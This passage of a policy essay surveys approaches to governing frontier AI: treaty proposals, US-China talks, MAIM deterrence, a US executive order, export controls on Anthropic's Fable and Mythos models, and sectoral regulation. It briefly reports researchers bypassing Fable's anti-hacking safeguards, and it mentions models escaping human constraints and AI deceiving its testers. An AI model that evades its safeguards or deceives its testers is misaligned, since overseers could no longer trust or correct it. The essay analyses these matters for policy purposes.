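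O'Keefe's plan is plausible because the United States and its allies control several of the hardest steps in producing the most advanced chips, so a country that wanted those chips would have a reason to join and follow the rules. The plan can start before every government agrees to it, which is an advantage over a universal treaty. But the incentive is weakest for a rival that can make its own chips, and the rival that matters most is working hard to do so.

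The most far-reaching proposal is a treaty to prevent premature superintelligence. The proposal argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, so it calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can continue safely. The treaty would cap the compute that anybody could use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. It would also prohibit some research, because better training methods would let a developer build a more dangerous model under the same cap. People could keep using existing AI. The proposal adds that a government might support a halt because it feared misuse or war, even if it did not believe in misalignment.

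"Pacing the Frontier" asked for much less. It requested that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. The letter does not specify the tools or call for a slowdown now. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he signed because he wanted companies to disclose more about their training runs and internal use of AI, and governments to build the capacity for international coordination that each side could verify. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signatory, mentioned antitrust law, which is one reason to ask a government for help because it can make it risky for competitors to agree among themselves to slow down.

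Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. But a count made on the day of publication, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or may not have heard about it.

Soares complained that the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the improved commute. thezvi agreed that the danger was greater than the letter implied but defended the wording, because people who disagree about the risk could all support preparing for it. The drawback is that we can tell little from a long list of signatures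 about how many signers accept the full argument.

Some American legislators have gone further than the employees did. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on frontier companies to coordinate. Their own laws regulate these companies one state at a time, but they wrote that joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

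### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Both published the terms, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two versions. They match closely, except that the Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese called it the "AI Dialogue".

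"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the American name is not an endorsement of the fears about superintelligence, though it sounds like one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that both sides would use the term. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), Beijing said publicly only that it respected the change.

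The published terms do not limit what either country may build, and they leave the incident channel vague. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

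The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US and China to fill these gaps by sharing methods of testing AI and warning each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese commentary republished by Wallstreetcn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), listed more basic questions, such as what counts as a major risk and how soon a government must report a model that has escaped control. The commentator thought further coordination would be impossible until the two countries agreed on such definitions.

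American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at least once, during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This is probably why both governments called the meeting planned for November the "next" exchange. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described that meeting as scheduled for the month. It is unclear whether it took place.

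Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said the two would create "joint guardrails". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found that China's official record of the meeting was short and added little.

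This understanding is much less firm than the September agreement, because the details come from American officials and the two governments have not published a joint text. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that a general approves a weapon once and lets it choose its own targets for years. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would do nothing about a misaligned model in a company's laboratory.

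Trump has rejected much of the case for joint restraint. The day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears of AI to "hoaxes" about climate change and Russia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said he would rather not combine efforts with China while America was ahead. He could still want a hotline, which is useful even to someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely.

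China's position has been harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported in mid-September that China had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering". Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原) on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

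That covers most of the argument for global restraint, and it appeared in a very official journal. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But it may be the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

The essay's recommendations are also far milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay proposes starting cooperation on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, on the theory that small successes build trust. Qing Yuan also condemns countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI and impose export controls, a description that fits the United States. In the terms of securitization theory, Qing Yuan treats humanity as the referent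 object, the thing to be protected, but objects when another state treats itself as one.

### The objection that superintelligence is undefined and unproven

Sceptics can object that the argument concerns a machine that nobody has defined or shown to be possible. "Human abilities in general" covers thousands of skills, and an AI may be superb at some and poor at others, so there may be no clear point at which it becomes superintelligent. A treaty banning superintelligence would be hard to enforce if inspectors could not recognise it. The intelligence explosion is also speculative, because it requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Progress might instead be limited by slow experiments or a shortage of chips, which better software cannot fix.

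Official usage has made the problem of definition worse. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and giving regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A single term for both spam filters and machines that could overthrow humanity is of little use to inspectors.

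Advocates have a good reply to the complaint about definitions. Their argument requires only that AI becomes capable enough to escape correction, whatever people call it, and "Pacing the Frontier" does not contain the word "superintelligence". Rules can also use a measurable proxy for the danger, as California's compute threshold does. A proxy will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but speed limits are also an imperfect proxy for dangerous driving, and drivers still have to obey them.

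The objection that the risk is unproven is harder to answer. Advocates reply, as Bostrom did in 2002, that people cannot wait for proof of a disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it. This is true, but the same reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable catastrophe. The argument is persuasive only if the probability of disaster is more than negligible, and estimates of that probability are mostly personal judgements on which informed people differ widely.

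The uncertainty matters more for some proposals than for others. Developing ways to slow AI down would be worthwhile even if the chance of needing them were small, because the effort is small compared with the harm it might prevent. Justifying a worldwide halt requires far more confidence in the premises, because if they are wrong, people would give up years of medical and economic progress for nothing.

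## The case for treating advanced AI as a national security matter

People who treat advanced AI as a national security matter want to protect a particular state, usually their own. Like advocates of global restraint, they worry about machines that nobody can control. They also worry about rival governments, terrorists and criminals using AI that follows their instructions. A government can adopt many of their remedies without a treaty, such as guarding its laboratories and testing its companies' models.

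Some people see advanced AI as both an extinction risk and a national security matter. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) later made probably the fullest case for the national security view. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

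The three agree that AI affects almost every sector, but they think comparing it with electricity hides the danger. They prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have both civilian and military uses. They consider the problem too broad and too serious for "piecemeal measures", which would presumably include leaving it to each sector's regulator.

### Rivals, terrorists and runaway AI

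A rival state could use AI to grow richer. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, the number of advanced chips a country owns may matter as much as the size of its workforce. The rival could also use AI to invent weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberattack that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact. In a worse case, AI locates every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, so the victim can no longer count on retaliating. A state that gained total dominance in this way would have what they call a "strategic monopoly".

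Terrorists and criminals are a threat because AI could give them abilities that only great powers used to have, such as making a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. Another threat is loss of control over AI itself.

AI that can hunt submarines is speculative, but powerful hacking tools already exist. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the company's Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its model, but even a lesser ability would be useful to spies and criminals.

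The best argument for giving this work to security agencies is that sectoral regulators lack the means to do it. People can accept this argument without believing in superintelligence. A banking regulator can make banks repair their software, but it cannot find out what a foreign army's hackers are planning or stop them from stealing a model from a laboratory in California. Intelligence agencies already do this kind of work. They can also test how well a model attacks real systems without publishing results that would help attackers.

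### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a way to deal with rival states. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine of nuclear deterrence.

1. A state considers an AI project that could give it unchallengeable power.
2. Its rivals lose however the project ends. If the state controls the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI endangers everyone.
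3. The rivals can stop the project, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. They can secretly corrupt the training of the model or, as a last resort, bomb the building.
4. The state expects them to do so and does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers have announced it.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Deterrence cannot restrain an AI that has escaped its owner, but the threat of sabotage might still deter the people deciding whether to build it.

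The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion to the state that completed it. If rivals could wreck nine out of ten such projects, the average return would be $100 billion, which only covers the cost. Any higher rate of sabotage would make the project lose money on average. If success were worth $10 trillion, rivals would have to wreck 99 out of 100 projects to have the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues think the winner might be able to reshape world affairs on its own terms, and a government that agreed might accept very poor odds. Fear that sabotage would lead to war could still hold it back.

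### Detection, red lines and escalation

Rivals can sabotage a project only if they know about it. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an outsider cannot easily tell what the chips inside are doing. The same chips could run a chatbot one day and automate AI research the next. A better training method might also let a state build dangerous AI with fewer chips than its rivals were looking for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend espionage and openness about data centres. They also call monitoring rival projects a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one that needs constant attention because each solution can create new difficulties.

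Another problem is deciding which projects to sabotage. MAIM is a response to "destabilizing" projects and bids for dominance, but AI improves gradually, and most companies developing it are trying to sell a product. If the danger point is the automation of AI research, which "Pacing the Frontier" said might be close, governments practising MAIM would need to say now how much automation they will tolerate.

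Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should agree on escalation ladders, so that each knows in advance which actions would provoke which responses. This is sensible but may take years. As of mid-November 2026, the United States and China had not said publicly which AI incidents would justify an alert on their new channel, though that is a much easier subject than which data centres they might attack.

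Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. A government whose data centre has been attacked may retaliate before it knows whether the attacker plans to stop there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they envisage covert operations as well as physical strikes. These measures would probably limit the damage from any one attack, but they would also make an attack easier to order. That strengthens the threat but makes it more likely that someone will carry it out.

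Timing makes this worse, because a rival that believes a project will soon be beyond its reach has a reason to strike early, even on weak evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this temptation and call MAIM only a "potentially stable" arrangement that would need careful maintenance. Their reasoning explains how a race for superintelligence could lead to war at least as well as it explains how to avoid one.

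### Non-proliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is little use against terrorists, who have no large data centres to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to keep dangerous AI from them, using measures modelled on the rules for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips, much as they track uranium, and stop people from smuggling them to terrorists and small pariah states. Developers would protect their model weights from theft. They would also screen customers' requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce known pathogens.

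This part of the plan is easier to accept than MAIM, because rival powers all have an interest in keeping such tools from terrorists. Its main gap is models with public weights, because neither guards nor customer checks can get weights back once a developer has released them.

The third part of the strategy is competitiveness, or making one's own country stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to manufacture advanced chips at home, because so much production depends on Taiwan and a conflict there could cut off the supply. They also favour AI-enabled weapons, easier immigration for AI scientists, and laws that limit what AI agents may do. The American government has similar priorities. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memo that pushed security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, and directed them to guard frontier models and data centres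 from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

These goals can undermine deterrence. A country that builds more chip factories and AI weapons may appear to its rivals to be seeking dominance. Rivals also cannot watch or sabotage a data centre that is safe from foreign spies, and MAIM depends on their being able to do both. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the conflict by concentrating on theft by "rogue actors", since security that stops a terrorist group might not stop a superpower. The White House, however, wants to keep out foreign states as well.

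### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which puts a narrower version of the national security view into practice. The order instructs government agencies and is not a statute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its text in the Federal Register, deals mainly with the danger of hacking.

Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems, and told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to look for software flaws, verify them and coordinate repairs. Agencies were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate. This part of the order supports individual sectors, since a small hospital can hardly be expected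 to defend itself against AI-assisted hackers alone.

A separate section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting civilian officials and others. Under this wording, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, nor would one that was merely hard to control.

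Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Officials might get much less than 30 days, and the release to partners could come well before the public release.

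The order gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they object to what they find. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licensing or advance approval for new models.

The government cited national security, put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models were covered, and asked companies to take part voluntarily. These are not the exceptional measures that securitization theory associates with appeals to security. California's law on frontier developers, which a civilian agency helps to administer, is stricter because it requires them to report serious incidents. Calling AI a security problem therefore does not determine how strict the rules will be.

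The national security view helps explain this, because if AI companies are a source of national strength, burdening them weakens the country. Trump opened the order by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and described security and "global AI dominance" as goals of the same policy.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

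The clause against licensing only limits how officials may read one section of the order, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

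According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on the evening of 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign adversaries, but the shutdown also took that tool from Americans who were defending their own systems.

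The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models. The letter required a licence for exports and threatened criminal penalties, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in the Miami Herald. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the restriction the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

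Earlier plans for export controls on AI models focused on the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply. Anthropic's customers used the model over the internet without receiving its weights, and experts told Reuters that export regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. The department may therefore have lacked the authority to issue the order.

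Anthropic complied, but argued that the danger was minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small, much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release only days earlier. On the public evidence, the order looks like an overreaction to this bypass.

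The government could still reasonably have worried about the next bypass. Anthropic admitted that perfect safeguards are probably impossible and that someone would probably find a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. Someone more worried about foreign hackers might reply that only trusted users should then have access to the most capable models.

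Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Lutnick's order might have been partly a continuation of that quarrel. But later that month officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, to hold back a model, so a general fear of AI-assisted hacking probably played a part.

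On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later he withdrew all the controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

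Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on procedures for its future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic publicly offered designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, much the same cooperation that the June order had described as voluntary.

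### Voluntary measures after June

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

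The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that these events amounted to a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank, had reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

The description fits Anthropic's case well, since Lutnick required a licence. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which agreed to a request and has not said it was threatened. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, and would have known that refusing could hurt its business. The delays were short, at 18 days for Fable and 12 for GPT-5.6.

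The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that presidents may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wanted Congress to define that power and let companies challenge its use in court. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Under formal licensing, companies would at least know what standard they had to meet, which they could not learn from a telephone call or a sudden letter.

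The administration still prefers agreements. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

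People who want binding rules also appeal to national security. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that the country's security was at stake and asked the government to mandate both safety standards, which it would set, and independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow.

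Several senators have proposed security measures. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a bill in July that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing frontier models before their public release. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* describes a milder bill that would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign adversaries. Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

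## The case for sector-specific rules

Supporters of sector-specific rules argue that AI harms people through its uses. A model that misjudges loan applicants does no damage until a bank relies on it. They conclude that governments should regulate each use through the agency that already oversees that field. An aviation regulator knows how aircraft fail, has the power to ground them, and has used it for decades. A new AI agency would have to learn aviation, medicine and banking from scratch.

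Supporters of sector-specific rules also object that rules on the technology burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. If a law treated all AI in insurance as high-risk, an insurer would face the same duties for software that reads scanned forms as for software that refuses claims. Such rules become outdated quickly because lawmakers have to describe a technology that keeps changing. California's compute threshold needs a review every year, whereas a law against selling cars with unsafe brakes works just as well if an AI designed the brakes.

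### Upgrading existing institutions

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue that AI is too widely useful, too hard to restrict and too gradual in its strategic effects for nuclear-style controls. They point out that institutions and national policies already govern almost every area where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. They want governments to upgrade these institutions and policies for AI, and they worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" would take time and energy away from more practical solutions.

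Advocates of sector-specific rules cite models such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Telecommunication Union, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. These bodies help people use widely available technology safely, while nuclear agreements are meant to keep a technology away from most countries.

The aviation model works partly because countries gain by following the rules. An airline can land in another country only if that country trusts its safety checks. A government that wants to use AI to hack its rivals has no such reason to cooperate. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that it was uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. A year later, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because it feared their hacking abilities, which makes at least some dangerous uses harder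 to treat as hypothetical.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made probably the most influential version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they group it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. Many readers misunderstood the word, so Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it did not mean mundane or predictable.

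Supporters of sector-specific rules argue that sector regulators have time to act because a new AI ability takes a long time to change the economy. Companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and a system has to do well at less important decisions before people trust it with important ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to cut corners on safety, but they see this as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all did it until regulation made them bear the costs of poor safety. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was part of the reason.

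Self-driving cars are a favourable example for sector-specific rules because a crash is easy to see and usually easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. Researchers still argue about how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early.

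Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from an attempt to trick an employee into giving up a password. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud however the criminal wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly fight bioterrorism by screening orders for dangerous materials.

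They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to cope with harm. They contrast it with non-proliferation, in which they include licences, export controls and bans on public model weights. They think non-proliferation is impractical because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Non-proliferation could also make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build models, thousands of products will depend on each model, and a single flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for much the same reason.

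Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so they did not answer most of the case for deterrence between states. They also admitted that some of their proposals, such as encouraging public model weights, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommended these proposals "cautiously", with a readiness to change course.

Some supporters of sector-specific rules regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, partly because a badly behaved system would fail its early trials. This argument is weaker for a system that can deceive its testers, though they treat such deception as an engineering problem. The argument also assumes that AI does little harm before deployment, but the July 2026 breach at OpenAI happened during testing.

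They want several regulators instead of one, and think regulators are right to concentrate on uses, but they also support transparency rules for developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Ben Lorica, a technology commentator who prefers to regulate AI through existing laws in each sector, makes similar exceptions. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he supports security requirements for companies that train frontier models, reports of serious internal incidents, and access for independent testers. By late 2026, some people who preferred sector-specific rules also supported some duties on developers.

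### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

The journalist Derek Thompson made the main objection to sector-specific rules in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its dangers were unusual enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on expected harm without waiting for evidence of actual harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Securitization theorists mean something similar by "exceptional measures". The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, soon after this exchange, did all three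 to some degree.

Criminals can use AI without first reorganising a company, so slow adoption offers no protection against them. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that AI might give attackers an advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They also accepted that limiting access to a model might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they estimated that comparable models with public weights would follow within months. They wanted governments to use that time to strengthen defences, for example by paying experts to find flaws in hospital software.

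They also acknowledged why governments had done so little of this. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and in their view the US federal government is not good at either. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, and in sectoral regulation too, because a government that cannot coordinate its agencies will struggle to regulate AI through a dozen of them.

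Their view of automated AI research has also developed. Narayanan's July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, breaks the historical pattern. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They reported that expert reviewers had rejected papers written by the AI agents in their test, which they planned to repeat regularly with better models. They also wrote that institutions "need serious reforms" and that resilience "must become central".

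These changes make the original argument more conditional without abandoning it. The 2025 essay recommended that policymakers reject non-proliferation, while the 2026 writings accept some temporary restrictions and name an event that could overturn the framework.

Their critics mostly dispute how fast AI will spread. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges six of their claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Some evidence now supports the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky conclude in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, sector regulators have less time than the 2025 essay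 assumed.

### Enforcing the law against present harms

Critics who worry mainly about discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs also want governments to focus on how AI is used, but they are less interested in letting it spread. They want agencies to act now against harms that people already suffer.

Employment law provides a simple example. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup because its recruitment software rejected older applicants, and the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The commission did not need an AI law, because Congress had banned age discrimination in hiring in 1967. But the software apparently applied a plain age limit, which is much easier to prove than a subtle bias in a large model.

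These critics can accept part of the normal-technology argument without accepting the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that, if AI is a normal technology, discrimination and inequality matter far more than the catastrophic risks. A legal scholar adds in a Jotwell review that their argument does not count against laws on current harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Others dislike the label itself, including the education writer Audrey Watters, who rejected it in a November 2026 talk (Watters, 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

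The main risk for this group is that agencies choose not to enforce the laws they have. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work without any change in discrimination law. Having existing regulators oversee AI protects people only if they have the staff and political support to act.

### Medical devices at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the best test of the sectoral approach, because it has reviewed medical AI since 1995. It regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excluded several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living. The law also excluded some software that advises doctors, if the doctors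 can check the basis for the advice.

A tool that looks for tumours in scans is therefore a device because it helps with diagnosis, but a program that schedules the scans is not, even if both use the same AI model. The FDA also chooses not to review some low-risk devices. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the agency often takes this approach to software for tasks such as logging weight or reminding patients to take their medicine.

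The evidence a maker needs depends on how risky and how new the device is.

| Type of device | Usual route to market | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Often no review before sale | That it follows general rules on quality, registration and incident reports |
| Moderate risk, similar to an existing device | "510(k)" notification | That it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale |
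| Low or moderate risk, but new in kind | "De novo" request | That suitable controls can make it reasonably safe and effective |
| High risk | Premarket approval | Clinical evidence that it is safe and effective |

FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the agency's list in July 2025, 96% of which had taken the 510(k) route. Under 510(k), the maker of a new scan reader would compare it with an older product that had the same purpose and submit test results. This is quicker than a clinical trial, but it gives less assurance if the evidence for the older product was weak. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes January 2025 draft guidance in which the FDA recommended testing AI devices on diverse groups of patients and in real-world settings.

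Updates have been particularly hard to fit into the FDA's system, which was designed for products such as hip implants that stay much the same after sale. A significant change normally requires a new submission, but AI developers may want to retrain their models often. Since 2022, a maker has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts a plan to retrain a scan-reading model every year on new images, the maker can do so without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

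This is a sensible solution that a general AI regulator might not have thought of, but it took six years to finalise. The FDA proposed it in 2019, Congress authorised it in 2022, and the final guidance for AI devices came out in August 2025. In that time, large language models went from a research topic to an everyday product.

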